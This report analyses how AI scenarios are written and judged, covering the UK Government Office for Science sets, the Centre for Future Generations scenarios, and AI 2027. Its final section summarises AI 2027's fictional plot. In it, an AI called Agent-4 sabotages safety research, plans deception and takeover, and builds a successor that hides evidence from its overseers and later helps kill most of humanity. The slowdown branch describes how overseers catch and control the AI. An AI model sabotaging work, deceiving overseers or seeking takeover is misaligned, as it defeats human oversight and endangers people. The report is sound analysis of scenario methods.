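# Exploration and Advocacy in AI Scenarios: Writing Them, Judging Them and Disclosing Their Purpose

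## What AI scenarios are and what they are written for

An AI scenario describes how advanced artificial intelligence might develop, as a connected series of events from a stated starting point, usually the present. Government offices, think tanks and independent researchers write them. Some want to prepare officials for several possible futures, some want to give their best guess about what will happen, and others want to win support for a policy. Many have more than one of these aims, which makes their scenarios harder to judge.

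Scenario writing is much older than the current interest in AI. Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, wrote the first scenarios in the 1950s, as Goeminne and Mutombo recount in *The Field of Scenarios*. Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business planning, and environmental researchers later applied it to climate and water. Computer scientists took it up late. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery for papers that used scenarios to look ahead at an emerging technology. They found 59 from the ten years to January 2025, of which 21 dealt mainly with AI. All but one of those 21 appeared in 2022 or later.

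### Scenario, forecast and conditional forecast

Scholars have never settled on one definition of a scenario. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) tried to resolve the disagreement by collecting claims in the literature about what a scenario "is" and combining the common parts. They conclude that a scenario is set in the future, refers to outside forces, is possible and plausible, and takes the form of a story. Their definition, which Crawford quotes in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, also requires scenarios to come in sets of meaningful alternatives. That condition would exclude several well-known AI scenarios that tell a single main story, so this report uses a looser definition: a scenario is a connected account of how the future could unfold from a stated starting point.

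An invented example helps distinguish a scenario from a forecast. Suppose someone wants to know how AI will change the telephone claims desks of British insurers. A scenario might begin in 2027, when one large insurer hands its claims calls to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Two rivals do the same to match its costs. The next winter, newspapers report mistakes in flood claims. By the end of 2029, most callers never speak to a person, and people with complicated claims wait longer than they used to.

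A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability, that can later be checked against events. From the same material, one could forecast a 60% probability that AI agents will handle more than half of these calls by the end of 2029. A conditional forecast gives the probability if something else happens. For example, the probability could fall to 25% if Parliament gives callers a right to speak to a person before the end of 2028.

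The three differ in how they can be checked. In January 2030 someone can count the calls and see whether the forecast event happened, though judging whether 60% was the right probability takes a long record of such forecasts. The conditional forecast can be tested only if Parliament passes the law. The scenario makes five claims in a row. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 0.8⁵ chance, or about 33%, so a story can be reasonable at every step and still probably not happen. The textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting*, from OTexts, makes the same distinction between forecasts, which usually aim at a likely outcome, and scenarios, each of which may have a low probability.

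Some definitions of a scenario exclude forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose definition appears in *Technology Support for Collaborative Preparation of Emergency Plans*, calls a scenario one image of how the future can unfold and adds that it "is not a forecast". That definition does not fit how people now write about AI. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027*, a dated, step-by-step story offered as its best guess about the impact of superhuman AI. The group wrote it as a scenario and asked readers to judge it as a forecast.

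### Sorting scenarios by the question they answer

The most useful classification for such cases includes predictive scenarios. Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues (2006) included them in *Scenario types and techniques*, knowing that Kahn and other pioneers would have rejected the usage but that many practitioners had adopted it. They sort scenarios by what a user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how someone can reach a given target. Each category has two sub-types, which Goeminne and Mutombo describe in turn.

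In this scheme, predictive scenarios are either forecasts or what-if scenarios. A forecast describes what will happen if the most likely development unfolds. A what-if scenario describes what will happen if a specified event of great importance occurs in the near future, so it is in effect a conditional forecast told at length. Authors often write what-if scenarios as a group of forecasts that share a storyline up to a branch point, the event or decision where it splits into different endings. For the insurers, the branch point could be the vote in Parliament, with one story for each result, and neither story has to be the most likely one.

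Explorative scenarios are either external or strategic, depending on what the user controls. External scenarios deal with factors beyond the user's control and leave out the user's own policies, so that the user can test those policies against each future. Strategic scenarios include the user's choices and describe what can happen if the user acts in a certain way. The same scenario can therefore be external for one user and strategic for another. A scenario about a new law is external for an insurer, which can't control the vote in Parliament, but strategic for the ministry that drafts the bill. The boundary between explorative and what-if scenarios is soft, but explorative scenarios tend to look further ahead and to describe futures that differ in structure and not just in one event.

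Normative scenarios start from a target, such as everyone with a disputed insurance claim reaching a person within ten minutes. A preserving scenario reaches the target by adjusting present arrangements. Insurers might rehire some staff and route difficult calls to them. Authors use a transforming scenario when the present structure blocks the change. If price competition puts every insurer that pays for staff at a disadvantage, better routing will not be enough, and the scenario needs a break in the trend, such as a public claims service. The usual technique is backcasting, in which authors describe the future they want and then work backwards to the changes it would need, often over 25 to 50 years.

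Goeminne and Mutombo expect most scenarios to be hybrids of these types, and suggest placing each by how predictive, explorative and normative its thinking is. Börjeson and colleagues note that one study can contain several types. Readers may therefore not learn much from a single label for a whole document, since it can contain a forecast on one page and a target on the next.

### Content and goal

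*An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003), published three years before the first typology, makes two distinctions that the first one lacks. It reviews about 70 scenario studies and lists 14 characteristics on which they differ. One is whether the content is descriptive or normative. Descriptive scenarios explore possible futures, while normative ones, as the paper uses the term, describe "probable or preferable futures".

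Because this definition includes the word "probable", it counts a plain best guess as normative, while Börjeson and colleagues would call it predictive. Crawford compared eight typologies and found that "normative" had different meanings in four of them. It is safer to use the narrower meaning, in which a normative scenario starts from an outcome its authors want and shows how people could reach it. Still, the wider usage has some basis. Van Notten and colleagues accept that one can justifiably call all scenarios normative, because they consist of their developers' interpretations, values and interests. If that is right, scenarios are descriptive only to a degree, and one that describes no ideal future may still lean towards a policy.

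Scenario projects also differ in their goals, which range from exploration to decision support. Exploratory projects aim to raise awareness, stimulate creative thinking and learn how social processes affect one another. The process can matter as much as the result, and some teams throw the finished scenarios away. Decision-support projects lay out paths to better and worse futures and may propose concrete options. Many projects do both in sequence. Shell, for example, first wrote broad global scenarios, then drew on them to write narrower ones that its operating companies could plan with.

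Combining the goals can go less smoothly. Van Notten and colleagues describe a Dutch project, *The Netherlands in 2030*, whose team presented three descriptive scenarios to the minister for housing, spatial planning and the environment. She asked for a fourth, normative scenario that incorporated current strategy. Van Notten and colleagues judged that this addition constrained the study's exploratory character. They do not say that the first three scenarios became less sound, but readers now saw them alongside one that included the government's strategy.

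### Why advocacy fits in none of the boxes

Authors write an advocacy scenario to win support for a policy, and neither typology has a category for it. Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by the user's question, and van Notten and colleagues sort them by features such as content and project goal. Advocacy depends on the effect authors want to have on readers, which they can seek with almost any type of scenario. For example, the overall aim of the European VISIONS project was to raise awareness of paths to sustainable development, which is a cause, yet van Notten and colleagues reasonably class the project as exploratory and descriptive.

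A typology based on the user's needs works best when the user has commissioned the scenario. Börjeson and colleagues also count as users the people at whom authors direct scenarios "even though they may not have asked for them". Readers of an advocacy scenario often did not ask for it, and its authors chose the question it answers.

The most familiar kind of advocacy describes a feared future. A trade union could publish the insurance story with a long chapter on flood victims arguing with software, and end by demanding the law. That story contains no target or ideal, so it would count as predictive or explorative under the 2006 typology.

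A best guess can also serve as an argument for a policy, even if its writers recommend nothing. When it projects what will happen if nothing changes, readers who dislike the outcome have a reason to want change. *The Limits to Growth*, which the Club of Rome published in 1972, used a computer model to project population, production and resource use. Goeminne and Mutombo read its results as trend forecasts that showed where the world was heading without profound change. Critics called the report alarmist, but it played an important role for the emerging environmental movement.

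Authors who present a set of futures still choose which ones to include, even though a set looks the most neutral because they need not favour any one future. Barnett and colleagues quote the scholar Selin's remark that scenarios are "always selective and political". In the Dutch study *The Netherlands in Triplicate*, for example, the Balanced Growth scenario was explicitly meant to show that economic growth and environmental protection could go together under certain conditions. A milder example from AI is *The future of AI*, in which the Centre for Future Generations presents five scenarios and explains that it chose them for plausibility and as thought-provoking, diverse starting points for policy. This rule is sensible and openly stated, but it means that the number of scenarios that turn out badly reflects how the Centre selected them, not how likely a bad outcome is.

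### Four meanings of "purpose"

People who disagree about what a scenario is for are often talking about different things. They may mean what the authors intend, the purpose stated in the text, the purpose the design favours, or how readers use it.

Intentions are the hardest of these to establish. A team can have several, its members can differ, and outsiders can judge only by what the team says and does. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project launched *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. In the launch post the group described its general mission as helping to make AGI (artificial general intelligence) "go well", and added that it had now "tried out both forecasting and planning". The group therefore wrote both of its big scenarios with the same aim, but that does not show whether either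 is accurate.

A scenario's stated purpose may have more than one part. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project wrote "Our goal is predictive accuracy" and denied that the scenario was a recommendation or exhortation. A few lines later, it said it hoped to start a broad conversation about how to "steer toward positive futures". The two statements are compatible, but they give readers two uses for the text, as a forecast and as a starting point for discussion.

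A scenario's design can favour a conclusion that its writers did not draw. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, left all UK policy intervention out of the scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) so that officials could test their own policies against them. These are external scenarios in the 2006 typology, used as its inventors intended. As a result, no new British policy reduces the harms they describe. The office notes that better futures are possible with the right intervention, and it warns in a key finding of serious harms "without government intervention". Campaigners can therefore cite scenarios designed for testing policy as a case for regulation.

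Finally, readers put scenarios to their own uses. The office had published an earlier set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, to help policymakers explore the implications of different futures, and departments used it to stress-test policies. But Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, listed that set in an entry called *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report* and credited it with advice on setting up special structures to govern AI. The news site Axios, in *First look* (2026), described *AI 2027* as a report "predicting dire outcomes", which leaves out the more hopeful of its two endings, and called *AI 2040* a "prescription".

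On stated purpose alone, the three works are easy to tell apart:

| Work | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, *AI Scenarios 2030* | Explore uncertainty and stress-test policy, without predicting |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | Give the authors' best guess as accurately as possible, without recommending |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Recommend a policy and stress-test it, without predicting its adoption |

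The recommendation in the last row also contains a conditional forecast. The AI Futures Project does not expect governments to carry out the plan in *AI 2040*, but it presents the effects the plan has in the story as predictions of what would happen if they did. Like the forecast about the insurers, this one can be tested only if somebody meets its condition.

Mixing purposes in this way may make a scenario less accurate. An author who wants readers to back a policy has a reason to pick the more alarming of two equally likely events, and to make the policy run more smoothly than it really would. The AI Futures Project argues for the opposite effect, saying that people who try to write a detailed, plausible story in which their policy succeeds will find that it is less likely to work than they thought. Both effects could be real, and evidence can partly settle which is stronger. There is also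 the question of what authors who mix purposes should disclose. Readers need to know an author's aim in order to allow for it, and they can't check a forecast unless they can distinguish it from the recommendation beside it.

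## Writing a set of scenarios to map a range of futures

To write a set of exploratory scenarios, authors usually pick a few critical uncertainties (important factors that are hard to predict), combine their possible outcomes, and write up a handful of the combinations. The British Government Office for Science has done this twice for AI and describes its steps in enough detail for others to follow.

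### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

Officials prepared the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. They used desk research and expert workshops to identify 27 sub-uncertainties, such as whether people can control AI systems and how much the world relies on global supply chains. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI is, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

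For each of the five uncertainties, the team wrote two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI systems improve gradually and answer requests under human oversight, while at the high end they set their own goals and improve themselves. The office calls this either/or treatment unrealistic, but it limits the possibilities to 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

The team then compared each outcome with every outcome of the other uncertainties, looking for pairs that could not sensibly occur together. There were 40 pairs to check, more than the 32 combinations, but a pair is much easier to judge than a whole combination. Rejecting one pair can also remove many combinations. For example, if the team had decided that people would never use weak AI very widely, it would have removed 2³ = 8 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could still take either value.

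The actual consistency check removed combinations that made no sense and left 13. Experts voted on these to help the office find five that were diverse and interesting enough, and the team wrote a full story for each. The experts were voting for futures worth thinking about, so an unlikely one could win.

Crossing uncertainties in this way quickly produces too many combinations to manage. Convergence Analysis, a group that researches AI scenarios, describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield whose variables give 486 combinations, and a study by Kilian and colleagues whose 14 variables give 15,116,544. Hua and Belfield mostly examined their variables one at a time, which is simpler but misses how the variables affect each other. For example, someone might prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but change their mind if making it safe turns out to be easy. Kilian and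 colleagues surveyed experts about each variable and used a computer to find four clusters in their forecasts, so the clusters can be no more accurate than those forecasts.

### The 2026 update

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios. It kept most of the earlier uncertainties but separated labour displacement from adoption, since how widely firms use AI is a different question from what happens to jobs. The office scored each of the resulting six uncertainties from 1 to 5, with 1 and 5 marking the lowest and highest outcomes it considered plausible for 2030. These scales allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the office wrote five scenarios. It drew heavily on its earlier set, in which four of the five have a named predecessor. It added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

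| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues, and AI matches most humans at most of these tasks. In Take-Off, progress accelerates until AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them.

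Scenarios on the same trajectory differ in what people do with the technology. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. The AI in Transformation Economy is about equally capable, but most firms use it to replace staff. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit goes overseas. A department that compares the two can see how much depends on adoption, ownership and cooperation when capability stays the same.

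### What the rules protect

The office leaves new UK policy out of its scenarios because if a scenario already contained a retraining programme, for example, a department could not tell what its own programme would add. The rule covers only Britain, so Take-Off can have the leading US companies become a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems. The rule is also hard to follow. In Augmented Growth, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, have agreed on safety standards for AI, which Britain could hardly have done without a policy.

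In 2023 the Government Office for Science also excluded every largely benign future, because most of the experts it consulted thought that good outcomes would require government action. This made the set a demanding test of plans to prevent harm, but less useful for checking whether a policy would itself do harm in a world that was going well. The 2026 rule that scenarios must show both risks and opportunities partly addresses this weakness, and is a reminder to departments to plan for benefits they could lose.

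The scenarios differ from one another so that testing a plan against all five doesn't repeat the same test. They are given no likelihoods, because officials might otherwise prepare only for the one ranked most likely.

### Testing a law against all five

Suppose Parliament is considering the law from the insurance example, which would give callers the right, from the end of 2028, to speak to a person. The law is meant to give people with complicated claims a fair hearing. An official would take each of the Government Office for Science scenarios as given, add the law, and ask whether it would still achieve this aim.

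In Slow Burn, customer service is among the most affected sectors, but most of the job losses are among junior staff. Insurers still have experienced people to take calls, so the law costs them little. In Open Frontier, financial firms have cut junior staff and some managers, and criminals also have cheap, capable AI. Fraudsters could flood the human line with automated calls, so insurers would need a way to check who is calling.

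Most firms in Augmented Growth keep people involved anyway. Callers reach someone easily, although many workers in this scenario can't do their jobs when the AI fails. In Transformation Economy, an AI worker costs much less than a human one, so the law becomes expensive. Insurers may also struggle to comply, because entry-level hiring has collapsed and experienced staff are leaving. In Take-Off, insurers obey the law but it achieves nothing, because callers reach a person who struggles to understand the AI's recommendations and almost always approves them.

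The test suggests two changes. The law should entitle callers to a person with the authority and information to overturn a decision. It should also require insurers to keep training new claims handlers, and this duty should start early because experienced staff take years to replace. Officials could then track how many beginners insurers hire and how often staff overrule the AI. The training duty matters mainly in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, so whether it is worth its cost depends on how likely such conditions are, which the test can't settle.

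### Five scenarios with ten endings

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The Centre says the scenarios rest on two variables: whether automated research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether a single dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI.

There are five scenarios, rather than the four that two variables with two values each would give, because the team worked from a longer list. According to the Centre for Future Generations' account of the method, the team began with 25 parameters and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories,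 and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts.

Each published scenario splits at a branch point into two endings. In Plateau, progress has slowed by 2027, and the leading company gambles on one enormous training run. In one ending, A bright winter, the new system is only slightly better, investors pull out, and society adapts to AI more gradually. In the other, Decentralised mayhem, the training run succeeds. A rival soon releases a comparable model that anyone can download, someone removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

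The British scenarios have no such splits. Paired endings make it harder for readers to assume that a starting point can lead to only one result. The team also used them to handle disagreement. It had first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but reviewers suggested that rival states might settle into a long stand-off, so it wrote an ending for each outcome.

### Is a "business-as-usual" future impossible?

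The Centre for Future Generations used an exploratory set of scenarios for advocacy. On the page that presents the scenarios, it calls non-disruptive futures "unlikely", but it titled the press release *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. It based the stronger claim on "all scenarios examined", in which it found significant transformation however capable AI became. It then called for more technical expertise in government, faster policymaking and better foresight, which is the Centre's own line of work.

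The set supports the claim only weakly, because A bright winter comes close to business as usual. The slower pace gives most people time to adapt, AI helps creative workers without replacing them, and by 2029 people increasingly see it as just another tool. The claim holds if business as usual means no change at all, since doctors use AI for diagnosis and cybercrime has risen, but few policymakers expect no change. If the phrase means that institutions can adjust at roughly their normal speed, the Centre's own ending is a counterexample.

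Even ten dramatic endings would have been weak evidence against an uneventful future, because the team removed combinations that it judged irrelevant to policy. That may have excluded futures in which little happens, since they give policymakers few decisions to make. Other authors have included such a future. "Business as usual" is the first of three scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek that Convergence Analysis describes. The Centre for Future Generations also considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, so readers can't conclude from its set that an uneventful future is unlikely.

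*The closing window for AI governance*, a companion article from the Centre for Future Generations, offers better evidence. It cites the language-learning company Duolingo, which told teams to prove that AI could not do a job before they hired someone; strikes by Hollywood writers and actors; and a study in which AI outperformed doctors at diagnosis. These examples suggest that AI was already changing work in 2025, and the Centre may well be right that much more change is coming. But this evidence would be just as strong without the scenarios. The same article says that the range of possible AI futures "remains extraordinarily wide", which fits the set of scenarios much better than the headline does.

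### Other ways for advocacy to enter a set

Authors can influence readers, intentionally or not, well before the publicity stage. The influence begins when they choose the uncertainties, which determine what the scenarios will contrast. Of the nine parameters that the Centre for Future Generations kept, two concern what AI can do, and the other seven concern safety, misuse, competition between developers or an international agreement. None concerns jobs, because the team considered job loss a consequence of more basic factors. That is reasonable, but it makes the set better suited to discussing treaties than unemployment. The Government Office for Science instead gave labour displacement its own scale, though it acknowledges that its "techno-political framing" pays less attention to matters such as loneliness and job quality.

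Discarded futures matter as much. The Centre left out the combination of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy. The published set doesn't follow this rule strictly. In the ending called The agent economy, open models are only slightly worse than the best and there is no large-scale misuse. Still, the rule tilts a set towards futures in which open models do harm, and readers who don't know about the rule could mistake the tilt for a finding.

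Something similar may have happened in 2023, when the Government Office for Science commissioned research on how the public saw its five scenarios. Participants put safety above capability and found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. They may well have felt that way already, but the office had removed every largely favourable future from the set they were responding to.

Scenario names can also influence readers. By 2026 the office had replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn, AI "Wild West" with Open Frontier, and AI Disrupts the Workforce with Transformation Economy. The new names sound less like judgements, and the office also wrote more about the opportunities that open models offer. The Centre's names are more colourful. In Silicon blackmail, US companies fight Europe's regulations by threatening to leave. In Licensed utopia, governments sign a treaty requiring companies to have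 a licence to build advanced AI. Unemployment also grows in that ending, and there are worries about the power of the licensed firms, but because of the name, a busy reader may remember only that the treaty led to utopia.

A set can also seem to have a central future when its writers have not named one. The Government Office for Science describes its three trajectories as a slowdown, a continuation and a take-off relative to current trends. Many readers will take "continuation" as the default and the others as departures from it, even though the office gives no likelihoods. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* tried to prevent this reading by stating that none of its scenarios was "central" or a best guess.

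Findings that hold in every scenario need particular care, because authors may have built them into the scenarios. The first key finding in the 2026 report is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. The evidence the office cites about AI progress supports this claim well, but the claim's presence in all five scenarios adds no further support, because the office defines even a capability score of 1 as AI that is substantially better than today's.

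The 2023 report recommended stronger international collaboration partly because "a consistent theme of the scenarios" was that problems are harder to manage when governments' measures are not global. The advice may be sound, but none of the five scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, so the set had no future with close cooperation to check the advice against.

Other findings do not hold in every scenario. The 2026 report says that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated", yet in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at the top. The finding is therefore a forecast from the office's wider research, and it implies that Open Frontier is less likely than the other scenarios. The office asks readers not to treat its findings as predictions, but the wording makes that difficult. For example, the Global Government Forum's *UK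 government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reported that "the government expects" this concentration to last.

### Whether to give probabilities

Climate researchers argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios long before anyone wrote scenarios about advanced AI. Van Vuuren and Riahi (2014) set out both positions in a presentation. Opponents say that when nobody knows enough to estimate probabilities, the numbers hide uncertainty behind "spuriously constructed expert opinion". Supporters reply that someone has to judge likelihood eventually, and that experts are better placed to do it than the people who use the scenarios.

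There is a strong case against assigning probabilities to detailed AI scenarios. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios, so the chance that any one of them comes true exactly as written is close to zero. A figure such as 15% for Take-Off would look precise, but readers would not know how closely events had to match the scenario for it to count as having happened. Officials might also stop preparing for a scenario with a low probability, which would defeat the purpose of a stress test.

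Without probabilities, however, readers may give five scenarios equal weight because each gets a chapter. Suppose the training duty in the insurance law costs £10 million a year and prevents £50 million of harm a year in conditions like those of Transformation Economy or Take-Off, but does nothing otherwise. The duty is worth having if the chance of such conditions is above 20%. An official who counts two scenarios out of five gets 40% and keeps it. If the real chance is 10%, keeping it is a mistake, and the official could not tell this from the scenarios.

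The EDHEC Climate Institute (2025) argues that investors need some guidance on how probable climate scenarios are. They can manage without probabilities for ordinary financial scenarios, because decades of market data give them a sense of how severe each one is, but they have no such record for climate change. By the same reasoning, people who use AI scenarios need this guidance too, since there is no historical record of how often AI progress takes off.

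Users will judge how likely the scenarios are if the authors don't. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its planning, but used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption and said that the question was not whether advanced AI would exist. That may be a sensible judgement, but it in effect gives the two slower scenarios a probability near zero and leaves the department's plans untested against them.

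Numbers attached to scenarios can be misdescribed, as the Forecasting Research Institute found with its panel of AI experts. Its *Introducing LEAP* reported that the experts gave a 28% chance to a scenario of slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance to one of rapid progress. A reader objected that the experts had been asked a different question, and the institute agreed to correct part of its wording. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a more accurate version, in which the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

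An expert would answer 23% if they were sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, or if they saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. The answer is a probability that the rapid scenario will be the panel's choice only in the second case. Being the closest of three descriptions is also a much weaker condition than coming true.

Forecasters can put a probability on a single measurable event more easily than on a whole story. Convergence Analysis suggests using scenarios to find the right questions to forecast, and the insurance test produced one. Officials could ask forecasters how likely it is that insurers will hire fewer than half as many beginners in 2030 as in 2026. The answer would help officials decide about the training duty, and they could keep using all five scenarios without assigning a probability to any of them.

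## Writing two contrasting endings: race and slowdown in AI 2027

*AI 2027* began as a single story about the future its writers thought most likely, and they added a second ending after finishing the first. The British and Brussels teams instead chose several futures at once for their variety. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025 on a website where readers follow one story to October 2027 and then choose an ending. The race ending leads to human extinction, and the slowdown ending leads to abundance and the settlement of space.

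### One period at a time

In August 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, described how the scenario was written in an episode of the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the project. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, Romeo Dean handled computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

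The AI Futures Project says it wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then scrapped the finished draft and repeated the process. For 2025 and 2026 it relied heavily on extrapolating existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It warns that the story is much less well grounded from 2027 on, when AI starts to speed up AI research and past trends become a less reliable guide.

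The team used about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, to help with the harder parts. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo said that when the writers reached 2027 they would stop, play several games and take ideas from them. They considered turning one game directly into the scenario but decided to write their own. In one game, players had their AIs build a lie detector that worked on humans. Rival leaders could then check each other's promises to keep a treaty, but the president also used it to test his own people's loyalty, and a coup and a countercoup followed. The idea remains in the published slowdown ending, which lists AI-powered lie detection as one way to verify a treaty between the US and China.

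More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology. Some worked in Washington think tanks or for members of Congress, and the team asked them how politics might go. Kokotajlo said nobody knew, so the team put in its best guess.

A writer who repeatedly asks what would most likely happen next will leave out unlikely events, even ones that would probably happen at some point. Lifland gives the example of an event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The writer would leave it out every month, but the chance that it happens at least once in the 30 months from the scenario's publication to the vote is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more such shocks, although each one would have given critics an easy target. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research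 Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of extinction from AI, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" for the same reason. The smoothness also affects the endings, because with few accidents along the way, one decision in October 2027 seems to matter more than it would in a messier world.

The AI Futures Project finished the race ending first and says it wasn't trying to reach any particular outcome. It then wrote the slowdown ending because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. In a box just before the choice, it explains that the race ending describes what seemed most plausible, while the slowdown ending describes what seemed most likely to leave humans in control from the same starting point.

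The race ending is therefore a forecast of what would follow a vote to continue. The slowdown ending assumes a good outcome and describes the most likely way to reach it, so it is partly a normative scenario. Neither ending forecasts what would most likely follow a vote to slow down.

### A vote of six to four

By September 2027 in the story, an American company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. Its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it plans to build a successor that will serve them.

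Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage that work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. These warning signs are circumstantial, and DeepCent, the fictional Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The vote is 6–4 in both endings, but two members switch sides, which reverses the decision.

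In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes to carry on. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, the warning signs go away, and the company's leaders take this as proof of safety. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 is superb at office politics and makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it serves a bargain between two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

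In the slowdown ending, the committee first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, so that they have to send each other messages in English. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English that people can read, so it can't plot without its overseers noticing. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By January 2028, the overseers have used it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned. Meanwhile the president uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%.

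The slowdown lasts only a few months. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a treaty with China without result. In February the president chooses to race for a decisive victory, and by April OpenBrain has superintelligence. After that the two endings share a lot, including robot factories and a US–China deal that the AIs negotiate. A passage about workers being happy to lose their jobs because AI manages the change so well appears in both almost word for word, with the AI's name changed. People in the race ending could not tell from their prosperity that anything was wrong. The difference between the endings is whether the American AI is aligned, and a few months' delay produces that difference only because the researchers find a method that works in time.

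### The luck the slowdown needs

The researchers have to solve alignment in about three months, and then correctly judge whether Safer-4 is aligned. AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. The alignment team knows it has "just one shot", because if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it is too late. They go ahead, and Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

China has to hold back as well. By December 2027 DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain, and Chinese leaders are considering war if they can't get a mutual slowdown. Some of the powerful people around OpenBrain fantasise about taking over the world but hesitate, partly because they fear their allies or the AIs would betray them. The committee keeps the 2028 election mostly fair. In a closing note, the AI Futures Project admits that this ending depends on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles",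 and that its assumptions about alignment are optimistic.

Lifland told AXRP that the team spent some time trying to write a slowdown ending that would still go well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They struggled to make it realistic from the scenario's starting point, because it needed the US and China to behave in ways they found very hard to believe. This difficulty is one of the project's most informative results, but readers of the published ending see only a route in which alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

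### What the authors said they were doing

AI 2027 states that its scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, the team adds that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation because they hope to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The team firmly denies doing this and hopes that the events it depicts will not happen. This denial makes sense for the race ending, since nobody would suspect the team of wanting extinction, but it is less helpful for the slowdown ending, because readers could reasonably wonder whether it is a plan.

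In the box before the choice, the team says that it does not endorse many of the actions in either branch and that its real policy recommendations will be quite different. Those recommendations came in 2026 with *AI 2040*. The team also says there that it thinks the slowdown choice is better than the race choice, so the disclaimer applies to most of what happens after the vote but not to the vote itself. The preface to the PDF edition describes how the AI Futures Project wrote the two endings and calls the second "more hopeful", but leaves out the statement that the scenario is not a recommendation.

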